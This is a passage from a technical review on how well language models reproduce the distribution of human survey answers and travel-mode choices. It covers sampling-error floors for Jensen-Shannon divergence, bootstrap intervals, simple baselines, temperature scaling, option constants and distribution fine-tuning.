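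The estimates are causal only if no other factor affected both the entropy and the score. The change of method could be one, since it coincided with instruction tuning. The analysis also assumes that more entropy has the same effect on every question, but it should help where people are divided and hurt where they agree. The −1.74 points are therefore evidence that concentration did some harm, but not a precise measure of how much.

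### Centaur against the instruction-tuned Llama

Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on choices from psychology experiments. Its cross-entropy training should preserve disagreement. Centaur scored 8.54, while the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.21 and the instruction-tuned version scored 16.56.

Both kinds of training improved on the base model, but on different questions. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided answers. Centaur's lower overall score on SimBench does not show that its kind of training is worse for the choices it was designed to predict, because SimBench's questions differ from the experiments Centaur was trained on.

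The smaller models had the opposite order. Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter model with the same specialist training, scored 14.50, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.12 and its instruction-tuned version −0.15. Minitaur also beat the much larger Centaur. The better type of training therefore seems to depend on the model's size, though two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

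### Evidence from 2026

The models in SimBench date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have surpassed them on many tasks. Studies from 2026 suggest that greater general ability has not removed the problem of concentrated answers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared three frontier models with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, and with Chiron, a version adapted to human behaviour. The models simulated participants in 15 social science studies that the researchers had kept out of Chiron's training.

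The stronger models had larger errors than the unadapted Qwen model in both the size of experimental effects and the distribution of answers. Their average effect-size error was between 1.25 and 3.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for Qwen. In one study, all three frontier models gave the same answer for every simulated participant in the same condition. Chiron's distribution error was 0.076, while the other models' errors were between 0.125 and 0.164.

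*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured accuracy and spread on 10,000 predictions of answers to the World Values Survey. A model fine-tuned on the survey was the most accurate, at 57.9%, but its answers were half as spread out as people's. Qwen 3.5 9B's answers had 73% of the human spread, but its accuracy was 38.4%.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, came closest to people's distribution of answers, though its answers were 22% more spread out than theirs. It was 50.3% accurate, so the most accurate model was not the closest in distribution. But Llama was both more accurate than Qwen and closer to people in spread, so a better fit does not always come with lower accuracy.

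Asking for a distribution also avoids some of these problems in newer studies. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the Jensen-Shannon divergence from answers to the US General Social Survey was 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. The models at best tied with simple statistical baselines at predicting individuals.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model with two versions of it fine-tuned on earlier survey data. The average variance of answers to 22 questions was 0.10 for people, 0.06 for the original model and 0.09 for both fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions ranked the questions by average answer almost as well as the original did.

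Realistic variance was not enough to make the full distributions match, because two sets of answers can have the same spread but different shares of people choosing each option. A statistical test found a difference between simulated and human answers on 20 of the 22 questions for the original model, 21 for one fine-tuned version and all 22 for the other.

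## Sampling error and baselines

Observed shares come from a limited number of people, so even a forecast equal to the true shares will usually differ slightly from the observed ones and have a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) above zero. A model's JSD means little unless it is compared with the JSD such a perfect forecast would get and with the scores of simple forecasts that need no language model.

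### The score of a perfect forecast

Suppose a large population has true shares pᵢ over K options, and a survey records the choices of n people drawn at random. The observed share of an option varies from one such survey to the next, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. When gaps are small, JSD in natural logs is about one eighth of the sum of the squared gaps, each divided by the option's share. Replacing the squared gaps with these variances gives the expected score of the true shares:

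E[JSD] ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n] / pᵢ = (1/8n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) = (K − 1) / (8n)

The shares cancel, so this floor depends only on the number of options and the sample size. With three travel modes and 200 choices, it is 2/1600, or 0.00125. With 400 choices it is 0.000625, and with nine modes and 200 choices it is 0.005.

Single samples vary a lot around this average. For three options, the chance that the JSD between the true shares and the shares in a sample of n choices exceeds x is about exp(−4nx). With 200 choices, half of all samples give a JSD below 0.0009, and one in twenty gives a JSD above 0.0037. For a population like the Swissmetro test set, the total variation distance between the true and sample shares would average 0.035, or about seven trips in 200.

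The formula requires that every option be expected to be chosen at least a few times. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves a related limit for entropy computed from counts. With K options and n answers, the estimate is too low on average by up to the order of K/n, and the error can stay large when there are fewer answers than options. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) bounds the error of divergences between two samples, and handles options missing from one sample with a separate argument.

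The floor is highest for small surveys. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who monitor computer networks for attacks. With 20 respondents and five options, the formula gives a floor of 0.025. Each model produced nearly the same distribution in ten runs, so the researchers concluded that the differences from people were systematic. But repeated runs only measure how much a model's answers vary, not how differently another 20 practitioners might have answered.

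### When the predictions are also counted answers

Both Swissmetro studies count one recorded answer per traveller, so the predicted shares contain chance variation too. If the answers and the choices came from two separate groups of n people, their variances would add and the expected JSD would double to (K − 1)/(4n).

In these studies, however, the answers and the choices concern the same travellers. If the sample happens to include many people who prefer the train, a good model will also predict more train trips. Correct answers add nothing to the gap between the shares, and errors in opposite directions cancel. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the expected score is:

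E[JSD] ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ eᵢ / (n² pᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the number of wrong answers in which option i was either the prediction or the actual choice. In the example of the town and the villages, a model that draws each answer from the person's true probabilities is wrong about 36 of 200 people. Its expected JSD is 0.00045, compared with 0.00125 for two separate groups. A model that was right about everyone would have a JSD of zero.

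### LiTransMC and its rivals

Alsaleh and Farooq report a JSD of 0.000245 for LiTransMC, equivalent to about four misplaced trips in 200 if the logs are natural. That JSD is below the floor of 0.00125, and even the true shares would give a value this low in only about 18% of samples.

The floor for counted answers is similar. LiTransMC's weighted F1 suggests that roughly 62 of its 200 answers were wrong. If the model confused the car with the Swissmetro in all of these, the expected JSD would be about 0.0009 even if it had no tendency to favour either mode. The expected JSD would be higher if some of the errors involved the train.

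The best untuned model, a version of DeepSeek R1, had a JSD of 0.000986, equivalent to about eight misplaced trips. This was the lowest score in 132 Swissmetro runs, so luck probably helped. The persona method of Liu, Li and Yin had a JSD of 0.00145 on 400 choices, once the scale error is corrected. The true shares would have a higher JSD than that in about one sample in ten. These scores cannot establish which of the three methods predicts shares best.

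GPT-4o with worked examples, by contrast, had a corrected JSD of 0.0075. If the 400 choices were independent, the true shares would give a value that high in fewer than one sample in 100,000.

The weighted F1 scores of LiTransMC and the persona method, 0.6845 and 0.683, differ by 0.15 points, which is less than the effect of one trip on either score. With about 69% of answers correct, accuracy has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points on 200 trips and 2.3 on 400. The difference between two such results has a margin of error of about 8 points. Each test set would need about 730,000 trips to reduce that margin to 0.15 points.

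### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty for almost any score. A program draws 200 cases at random from a test set of 200, returning each case before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It computes the score, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

Meister and colleagues used this method for their average total variation distances. With stated distributions, Claude Opus scored 0.226 and GPT-4 scored 0.229, each with a margin of 0.006, so the order of the two is uncertain. Llama 3 70B, at 0.244 with the same margin, was probably worse than both.

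When two models have answered the same questions, a paired bootstrap is more informative. It resamples the same questions for both models and computes the difference in their scores each time, so variation in question difficulty largely cancels. Suppose LiTransMC got 12 more of the same 200 trips right than the untuned Gemma 3 12B, which is roughly what their F1 scores imply. If exactly one of the two models was right on 40 trips, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 24 trips, so even the benefit of fine-tuning would be less certain than it appears from the scores.

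The ordinary bootstrap works badly for a JSD near zero. Each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, and because JSD cannot be negative, the added noise tends to raise the score. With the 62 errors assumed above, LiTransMC's resampled scores would average about 0.0012, five times the reported value.

An interval for the gap in each option's share avoids this problem. Under the same assumption, the interval for LiTransMC's gap of 2 percentage points would run from about −6 to +10 points, so the tiny JSD is compatible with a sizeable error in the shares.

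### Repeated answers and survey weights

Resampling single choices would treat a Swissmetro respondent's nine choices as those of nine people and make the interval too narrow. The solution is to resample whole respondents, keeping all of a person's answers together. If each person gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the effective number of independent answers is:

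effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 200 people, nine choices each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,800 choices are worth only 360 independent ones for estimating shares.

Cheng resampled both the simulated travellers and the real respondents in the New York study. Adjusting the constants reduced JSD by 0.153, with a 95% interval of 0.141 to 0.166, so sampling error cannot explain the improvement. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) based its 139 comparisons for each model on only 40 respondents. It therefore reports descriptive statistics and avoids significance tests that assume independence.

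Repeated answers from the same person also matter when researchers divide data into training and test sets. Cheng put 2,382 people in the training set and 986 others in the test set. Alsaleh and Farooq drew 200 individual observations at random for testing, so LiTransMC may have trained on other choices by the same people.

Survey weights correct for over- or underrepresented groups but also reduce the effective sample size. In the 400 test choices of Liu, Li and Yin, 85% came from men. Weighting these choices to represent a population that is half female would give each choice by a woman a weight of 3.33 and each choice by a man 0.59, and would reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², from 400 to 204. The predictions need the same weights as the choices, or the two sets of shares will describe different populations.

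### People as a reference level

Researchers can also estimate sampling error without a formula, by splitting the respondents into two random halves and comparing them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did this 1,000 times. Across the questions, the average answers in the two halves correlated at 0.98, while the original model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.71. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the model's error on this measure.

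For differences between ideological groups, the two halves had a correlation of 0.35. One fine-tuned model had a higher correlation with a half-sample, 0.47, which is possible because a prediction has no sampling noise, while the other half-sample does. For JSD, the expected value between two halves of a sample of n people is (K − 1)/(2n), four times the score of a perfect forecast against the full sample. Matching the split-half score is therefore a good result, but a model can still do better.

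The split has to keep each person's answers together. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) kept each respondent in the same half for all questions. It found that about a fifth of the variance in survey averages between societies was sampling noise.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of random groups of the original respondents with those of the whole sample. On two sets of American opinion questions, the average Wasserstein distance between them, used here as the human level, was 0.031 and 0.033. A uniform forecast scored 0.178 and 0.208. With the best of three prompt formats, an untuned Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 and 0.160, closing 27% of the gap between the uniform forecast and the human level on both sets. With another format, it scored 0.209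 and 0.247, worse than the uniform forecast.

For individual predictions, a natural comparison is how often people repeat their own answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that people repeated their answers 82% of the time across 68 questions, while a language model predicted their answers with 76% accuracy. A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people repeat themselves. Someone who chose afresh each time with the 60/30/10 probabilities from the earlier travel example would repeat an answer 46% of the time, but a model that always predicted the car would be right 60% of the time.

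### Four baselines

Every study should report the scores of four simple forecasts: a uniform distribution, a forecast that puts all the probability on the most common option in the training data, each option's overall share in the training data, and a conventional choice model, such as a multinomial logit, fitted to the same data and given the same information.

The table applies them to the Swissmetro test set of Liu, Li and Yin. The preprint does not give the training shares, so the table uses the shares in the full Swissmetro dataset instead.

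| Forecast | Total variation | JSD (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Swissmetro" | 0.468 | 0.198 |
| Uniform | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Multinomial logit | 0.242 | 0.0335 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.117 | 0.0075 |
| Full-dataset shares | 0.080 | 0.0040 |
| Persona from fitted function | 0.036 | 0.0014 |

The full-dataset shares use no information about individual travellers, yet they were closer than GPT-4o with examples and much closer than the logit model. The persona method did better than all three.

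The logit result is suspiciously poor. If a logit model has a constant for each option, its average predicted probabilities over the training data exactly match the shares in that data. The prediction of 77.5% for the Swissmetro suggests that the researchers instead counted how often the model ranked each option first, or that its training sample was very different. A fair baseline for shares would use the averaged probabilities.

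The uniform forecast had an average total variation distance of 0.363 in the opinion benchmark of Meister and colleagues. That was better than the token probabilities of all three models they tested this way, but worse than every model's stated distributions. Comparing it with the 30-letter sequences should also allow for the distance of 0.115 that comes from drawing only 30 answers.

That allowance covers noise in the model's sequence but not in the human data. The book ratings came from about 18 people per book and group. If the true ratings were spread evenly over the four answers, the distribution of 18 people's ratings would be about 0.17 away from the true distribution on average, so a perfect forecast would look considerably worse on books than it was.

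Meister and colleagues give a distance of 0.712 for the majority baseline, which puts all probability on people's most common answer. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, under which the distance should equal one minus that answer's share. The average share would then be only 29%. On a question with four options, that would make people's answers nearly uniform, but the uniform forecast has a distance of 0.363 from them. If the calculation left out the factor of one half, the correct value would be 0.356, about the same as for the uniform forecast.

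Cheng's results show how much the choice of baseline matters for individual cross-entropy. On 32,204 New York trips with seven modes, a uniform forecast would score ln 7, or 1.95. A forecast using the training shares scored 1.43, and a fitted logit model scored 1.03. A language model that scored 1.30 would beat the training shares but still be much worse than the logit model.

Cheng did not test a language model on that task, but did use GPT-4o mini to plan simulated travellers' days. The fitted choice model alone had a JSD of 0.0011, compared with 0.036 to 0.045 for the versions with GPT-4o mini.

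Similar comparisons have changed the interpretation of several survey studies. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the World Values Survey than a baseline fitted to demographic data. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models approximated people's average answers well but predicted the distributions less accurately than simply using the share of all respondents who chose each answer. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the best of 37 models scored 0.81, where higher is better. A copula, a statistical model of how answers to different questions vary together, scored 0.82 when fitted to other respondents' answers.

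### Flat targets and the Mongolia ranking

A model that spreads its probability evenly will score well wherever people's answers are spread evenly. Suppose 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of people choose the four answers to a question. A forecast of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30% swaps the shares of the most and least common answers, but its total variation distance is only 0.10. If people's answers were 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the same forecast would have a distance of 0.50.

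This helps to explain an odd result in *Speak vs. Know*. Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers to the World Values Survey matched the stated distributions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The prompts did not name a country, so the ranking compared every country with the same set of forecasts. The score, which uses the Wasserstein distance, is 1 for a perfect match:

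| Country | Uniform forecast | OLMo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.025 |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.092 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.017 |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but a uniform forecast scores much better for Mongolia than for the United States because Mongolian opinions are more evenly spread. OLMo closed 46% of the gap between the uniform forecast and a perfect score for the United States, but only 18% for Mongolia. SimBench accounts for this difference in baselines by including a comparison with the uniform forecast in its score.

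Liu, Kaneko and Chu instead addressed the problem by averaging the stated distributions with the more concentrated token probabilities. Mongolia then fell from second to tenth place for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across six models, the largest fall of any country. They did not rule out that the model's opinions really are close to Mongolian ones, but a high score against such evenly spread answers is weak evidence that they are.

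## Methods that bring model probabilities closer to observed shares

Personas moved GPT-4o's predicted shares closer to the observed ones, and fine-tuning did the same for LiTransMC. Other methods correct the probabilities a model has already produced, or train the model on whole distributions. They differ in how much they can change and in the data they need:

| Method | What it changes | Score it optimises | Data it needs | Can top-1 picks change? |
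|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number | cross-entropy, KL divergence or Wasserstein distance | some observed answers | no |
| Option constants | one number per option | log-likelihood, or the gap in shares | individual choices or overall shares | yes |
| Supervised correction | a function applied to each predicted share | mean squared error | observed shares on other questions | yes |
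| Distribution fine-tuning | the model's parameters | usually cross-entropy or KL divergence | observed shares for many questions or groups | yes |
| Training to sample | the model's parameters | squared gap between output and target | target distributions | yes |

### Temperature scaling

In temperature scaling, a researcher finds the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best fit a set of known answers, then applies it to new cases:

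qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature scaling divides the log ratio of any two options' probabilities by T, so ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = (1/T) ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), where p and q are the probabilities before and after scaling. Since T is positive, the more likely option stays more likely, so the top-1 pick and its accuracy don't change. Suppose an overconfident model assigns a traveller probabilities of 2% for the train, 90% for the Swissmetro and 8% for the car. At T = 2, these become 10%, 69% and 21%. If the traveller drives, the log loss falls from 2.53 to 1.58, but the top-1 pick is still the Swissmetro.

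Changing the temperature does not fix a model that ranks the options wrongly. The swapped predictor gives town residents a 10% chance of taking the train when 90% take it. Its cross-entropy falls from 2.083 to a minimum of 0.693 at infinite temperature, where the model becomes the even predictor. Its top-1 accuracy stays at 0.1 at every finite temperature.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how much adjusting the temperature of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, could bring its answers closer to people's on American opinion questions. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 without a correction and 0.17 with a single temperature for all questions. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, half the uncorrected distance. That choice requires the answers the model is supposed to predict, so 0.11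 is roughly the lowest distance that temperature alone could reach.

Other studies also fit the temperature to the answers they score against. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) chose a temperature for each model and each set of test questions by minimising KL divergence from pupils' answers, and describes the result as a best case. A fair test would fit the temperature on some questions and score the model on others.

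When answers are ordered, changing the temperature also changes the average answer. If a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to answers 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.50. It falls to 1.24 at T = 0.5 and rises to 1.72 at T = 2. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error in predicted survey answers with every kind of prompt tested.

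Giving a model more information about respondents can restore variety in its answers better than raising the temperature. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, people's answers to six questions had an average entropy of 2.20 bits, while the answers of a model with no information about the respondents had 1.24. Giving the model each person's answers from one other questionnaire raised its entropy to 2.01 bits at the same temperature. No temperature increase had a comparable effect.

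### Option constants

Temperature treats all options alike, so it cannot directly correct a model that gives too much probability to the car in particular. Transport researchers correct such errors with *option constants*, numbers added to the value of each option in a logit model. The same idea works for a language model's probabilities:

Vᵢ = (1/T) ln pᵢ + αᵢ

When all the constants αᵢ are zero, this method is temperature scaling. A positive constant for the train raises every traveller's predicted probability of taking it, which can change some top-1 picks.

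The log-likelihood shows why a logit model with a full set of constants matches the shares in its fitting sample. Let yₙᵢ be 1 if person n chose option i and 0 otherwise. A small increase in αᵢ raises the log-probability of the recorded choice at a rate of 1 − Pₙ(i) for a person who chose i, and lowers it at a rate of Pₙ(i) for anyone else. Adding these effects gives the slope of the log-likelihood:

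∂LL/∂αᵢ = Σₙ [yₙᵢ − Pₙ(i)]

At the maximum of the log-likelihood, the slope with respect to an option's constant is zero, so Σₙ yₙᵢ = Σₙ Pₙ(i), meaning that the number of people who chose the option equals the sum of its predicted probabilities. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, derives the general rule for every attribute in a logit model where each option's value is a weighted sum of attributes. The rule covers constants because a constant is an attribute that equals 1 for one option and 0 for the others. One fewer constant than there are options is enough to match the totals for every option, because each person's probabilities sum to one.

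The match therefore results from the fitting method. A logit model with the constants would reproduce the shares of its fitting sample exactly even if its other attributes were random numbers. Without the constants, even a model with sensible attributes can miss the shares. In *Exercise 1*, a teaching example about heating systems, a logit model with only two cost variables gave one system an average probability of 52%, although 64% of customers chose it.

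Leaving out the constants can also distort the model's other coefficients. *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling* (Tardiff, 1978) gives an example in which 10% of men and 10% of women take the bus. A model with a variable for women but no constant can only predict 50% for men. The coefficient for women then has to be −2.2 to match their 10% share, which makes sex appear to have a large effect on bus use.

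Planners often adjust the constants afterwards to match a survey. SANDAG's *Calibration*, a guide from San Diego's regional planning agency, gives the rule:

new αᵢ = old αᵢ + ln(observed share / predicted share)

Suppose a model gives half of the travellers a 90% chance of taking the train and the other half a 30% chance. The predicted share is then 60%, but the observed share is 50%. One adjustment lowers the predicted share to 54%, and a second lowers it to 52%. Several adjustments are needed because each option's probability also depends on the other options' constants. Once the predicted share reaches 50%, the two groups' probabilities are 82% and 18%, but the procedure does not check whether these are right for either group.

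*Agent-Based Transport Model Calibration via Online Stochastic Batch Optimization* (2026) adjusted the constants for car, walking and cycling in a Swiss traffic simulation. Within 60 rounds, the simulated shares matched those of a national travel survey. Because the adjustment targeted those same shares, the match shows that the adjustment works but doesn't show that the simulation can forecast.

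### What the language model adds in CALM

Cheng's simulation of New York travel is a better test because the comparison used new respondents. However, the version whose JSD fell from 0.156 to 0.004 is a conventional choice model with no language model in it. It has constants for bus, taxi, car, walking, cycling and commuter rail, all relative to the subway.

Cheng also tested a version in which a fixed program, instead of the language model, planned each traveller's day. In that version, the constants reduced JSD only from 0.153 to 0.052, probably because the planner decides which modes a traveller considers, and a constant cannot assign travellers to a mode the planner has left out.

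GPT-4o mini took the planner's place in a separate experiment, with 75 simulated travellers over four days:

| Version | JSD of mode shares | Rate of switching modes | Error in trip times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice model only | 0.001 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| With GPT-4o mini | 0.045 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| With GPT-4o mini and memory | 0.036 | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Full system | 0.038 | 0.32 | 1.23 |

The language model made the mode shares much worse and the trip times slightly better. It also made travellers switch modes less often, which may be more realistic, but Cheng gives no switching rate for real respondents. The experiment did not score individual predictions. A separate logit model without a language model predicted 59% of individual trips correctly, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common mode.

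### Correcting predicted distributions

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) trains a regression to turn a model's predicted shares into observed ones, using questions with known observed shares. If a model predicts 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% for four answers and the observed shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, each pair of numbers, such as 60% and 25%, is a training example. For a new question, the regression converts each predicted share separately, and the results are rescaled to sum to 100%.

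They tested 15 models on three surveys and scored the distributions with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, where 100 is a perfect match. These are the averages for five of the models when the prompt did not describe a group:

| How the model gave its distribution | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Five answers to the same prompt | 64.0 | 84.6 |
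| Five answers to reworded prompts | 64.1 | 84.6 |

Across all settings, the correction raised the score by an average of 16.3%, and one to ten known distributions were often enough to learn it. Most of the gain came from the counted answers, which began much further from people's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest of the five models when they stated percentages, and the correction left its score at 91.7 on American opinion questions but lowered it from 89.3 to 87.7 on questions about science and health.

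Some of the improvement may have little to do with what the models predicted. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had a corrected score of exactly 80.3. That would happen if the predictions were uninformative and the regression returned nearly equal shares for every answer. Scoring a uniform forecast in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from this. Each test set also had only a tenth of the questions, which is one or two for the science survey and about four for each of the others.

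The correction raised the average score for Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1 but lowered it for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. Kambhatla and colleagues used one regression for all the groups in a survey, so a change that helped poorly predicted groups could hurt those the models already predicted well.

### Fine-tuning on distributions

Fine-tuning can change how the model ranks the options by probability, which temperature scaling cannot do. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B to match the observed shares on 70% of the opinion questions, using cross-entropy between those shares and the token probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones. Fine-tuning clearly did better than a single temperature and came close to the 0.11 achieved by choosing a temperature for each question with the answers known.

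As a side effect, the training made the model less accurate on a general-knowledge test in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo shows. When Jo instead trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its general knowledge improved, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied whether fine-tuning restores the variety of people's answers. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers are the same, Σᵢ pᵢ², and divided the model's value by people's. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers were too alike. After fine-tuning on enough survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on three surveys. The researchers also proved that the model's probability differs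 from people's by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), so a model that fits people's distribution well must have about the right variety.

The reverse does not hold, since the distributions 60/30/10 and 10/30/60 both give a probability of 0.46 that two answers match.

A model fine-tuned on a survey should also be compared with the survey itself. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, sampled 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys and tried to predict the shares in the full data. Their simplest baseline just used the shares in the sample. These are the average results for Qwen3-32B:

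| Forecast | Wasserstein distance | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.942 | 0.238 |
| Shares in the sample | 0.135 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary distribution fine-tuning | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.103 | 0.008 |

Ordinary fine-tuning greatly improved the model, but its predictions were barely more accurate than the sample it was trained on. Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second training stage that uses pairs of groups differing in one characteristic, such as living in a town or in the country. It estimates from many pairs how answers shift between such groups, then trains the prediction for the smaller group to follow that shift from the larger one. Small groups have the noisiest shares, so they benefit most from information about other groups. Huang, Li and Shao estimate that the method reaches the same accuracy with 53% to 69% less survey data.

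The new method did not improve on the sample shares in the Chinese family survey, where both had a JSD of 0.008. The study did not test any of the older statistical models that share information between small groups, so it is unclear how much of the gain needs a language model. The study also did not report accuracy for individuals.

SHALA-LLM uses reinforcement learning to train the distributions a model states, and it improved both weighted F1 and the match with people's votes on ChaosNLI. The reward is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance from the votes, multiplied by the votes' normalized entropy. Training reduced the distance on ChaosNLI from 0.375 to 0.181. Without the entropy weighting, the distance still fell to 0.192, so most of the improvement came from rewarding a match with the votes. Top-1 accuracy against the majority answer was 76.8% with the weighting and 73.6% without it.

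Because the reward is weighted by the entropy of people's answers, it is zero when everyone gave the same answer, whatever the model predicts, so unanimous cases contribute nothing to training. The gains were smaller where fewer people had judged each item. On recordings of emotional speech with 5 to 12 judgments each, Wu and colleagues report that the distance fell from 0.640 to 0.544 and accuracy rose from 42.1% to 49.6%.

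### Training a model to sample what it states

In *Sample What You Say*, the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of landing heads, and a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after.

For each prompt, the training collects 64 answers and gives every answer its own reward:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other 63 answers)

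Suppose the target is 60% car, 30% train and 10% bus, and the model answers "car" 58 times and "train" 6 times. Each "car" answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.60 − 57/63) = −0.61, and each "train" answer gets 2 × (0.30 − 5/63) = +0.44. These rewards make the model less likely to answer "car" and more likely to answer "train". Giving every answer in the group the same score would not work, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which would leave zero for all of them.

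The study measures *excess total variation*, the distance from the target minus what a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The median results, leaving out one family of distributions with many rare outcomes except in the last row, were:

| Targets | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
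| New families of distributions | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

For the new families, even the best temperature for each target reduced the excess only to 0.478, while training with cross-entropy reduced it to 0.406. Cross-entropy training did better than the new method on new parameters, at 0.094, but it lowered a general-knowledge score from 58% to 48% and an instruction-following score from 51% to 28%. The new method left both scores nearly unchanged.

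In most of these tests, the prompt contained the target distribution, so success shows that a model can follow a distribution it is given, not that it can predict people's choices. A version trained on urn draws and opinion surveys came closer to prediction. When the prompts gave only context, such as the respondent's country, and no probabilities, training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess.

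### New questions, groups and years

A correction is most useful if it works for questions and populations without observed shares, because a forecast is unnecessary where the shares are already known. Jo trained the Llama model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. Results improved for almost every combination of training and test topics. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on politics or Covid.

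Related opinions may explain those gains, but a general reduction in overconfidence would also help on every topic. Comparing each result with that of a single temperature fitted to the training topic would help separate the two explanations. A general fix can carry over well. For example, Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that a setting for mixing stated and token distributions worked about as well on other surveys as on the one used to choose it.

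Huang, Li and Shao tested new questions and new countries using the World Values Survey. The table shows the JSD for Qwen3-32B, with the result for known questions in the same survey for comparison:

| Test | Untuned model | Distribution Shift Alignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, more respondents | 0.214 | 0.011 | 95% |
| New questions | 0.342 | 0.183 | 46% |
| New countries | 0.317 | 0.169 | 47% |
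| New questions and countries | 0.281 | 0.180 | 36% |

The first row comes from a separate experiment whose Wasserstein distances are on a different scale, and its JSDs may be too. Even if the other rows were square roots of divergences, the reduction for new questions would be 71%, well below 95%. Much of the gain on known questions therefore came from knowing their shares. For new countries, the study did not include an obvious baseline, the average answer to the same question in the 46 training countries.

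A new option such as the Swissmetro is even harder to calibrate because, until it exists, there is no observed share of real trips to fit its constant to. A constant fitted to answers about hypothetical trips may not hold for real ones.

There is little evidence about later years. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that opinions change and that a correction may need new survey data, but they did not test this. One solution is to measure the model's error again in every survey. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combine predictions for a large population file with a smaller survey of real people:

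estimated share = average prediction in the file + average of (actual choice − prediction) in the survey

Suppose a model predicts that 40% of the people in a census file take the train. For the respondents to a new survey, it predicts 42%, but only 35% do. Subtracting this 7-point overestimate from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 33% for the census file. If the survey and the file represent the same population, this corrects the model's average error even when the question or the year is new.

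This method still requires a survey, and the model only makes it more precise. If the predictions explain a fraction R² of the variation between people, a survey of n people becomes as precise as one of about n / (1 − R²). Across 83 questions from two American surveys, conventional prediction models increased the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%, equivalent to 28 to 48 extra interviews in a survey of 400 people. Wei and Zhu found that language models increased it by less.
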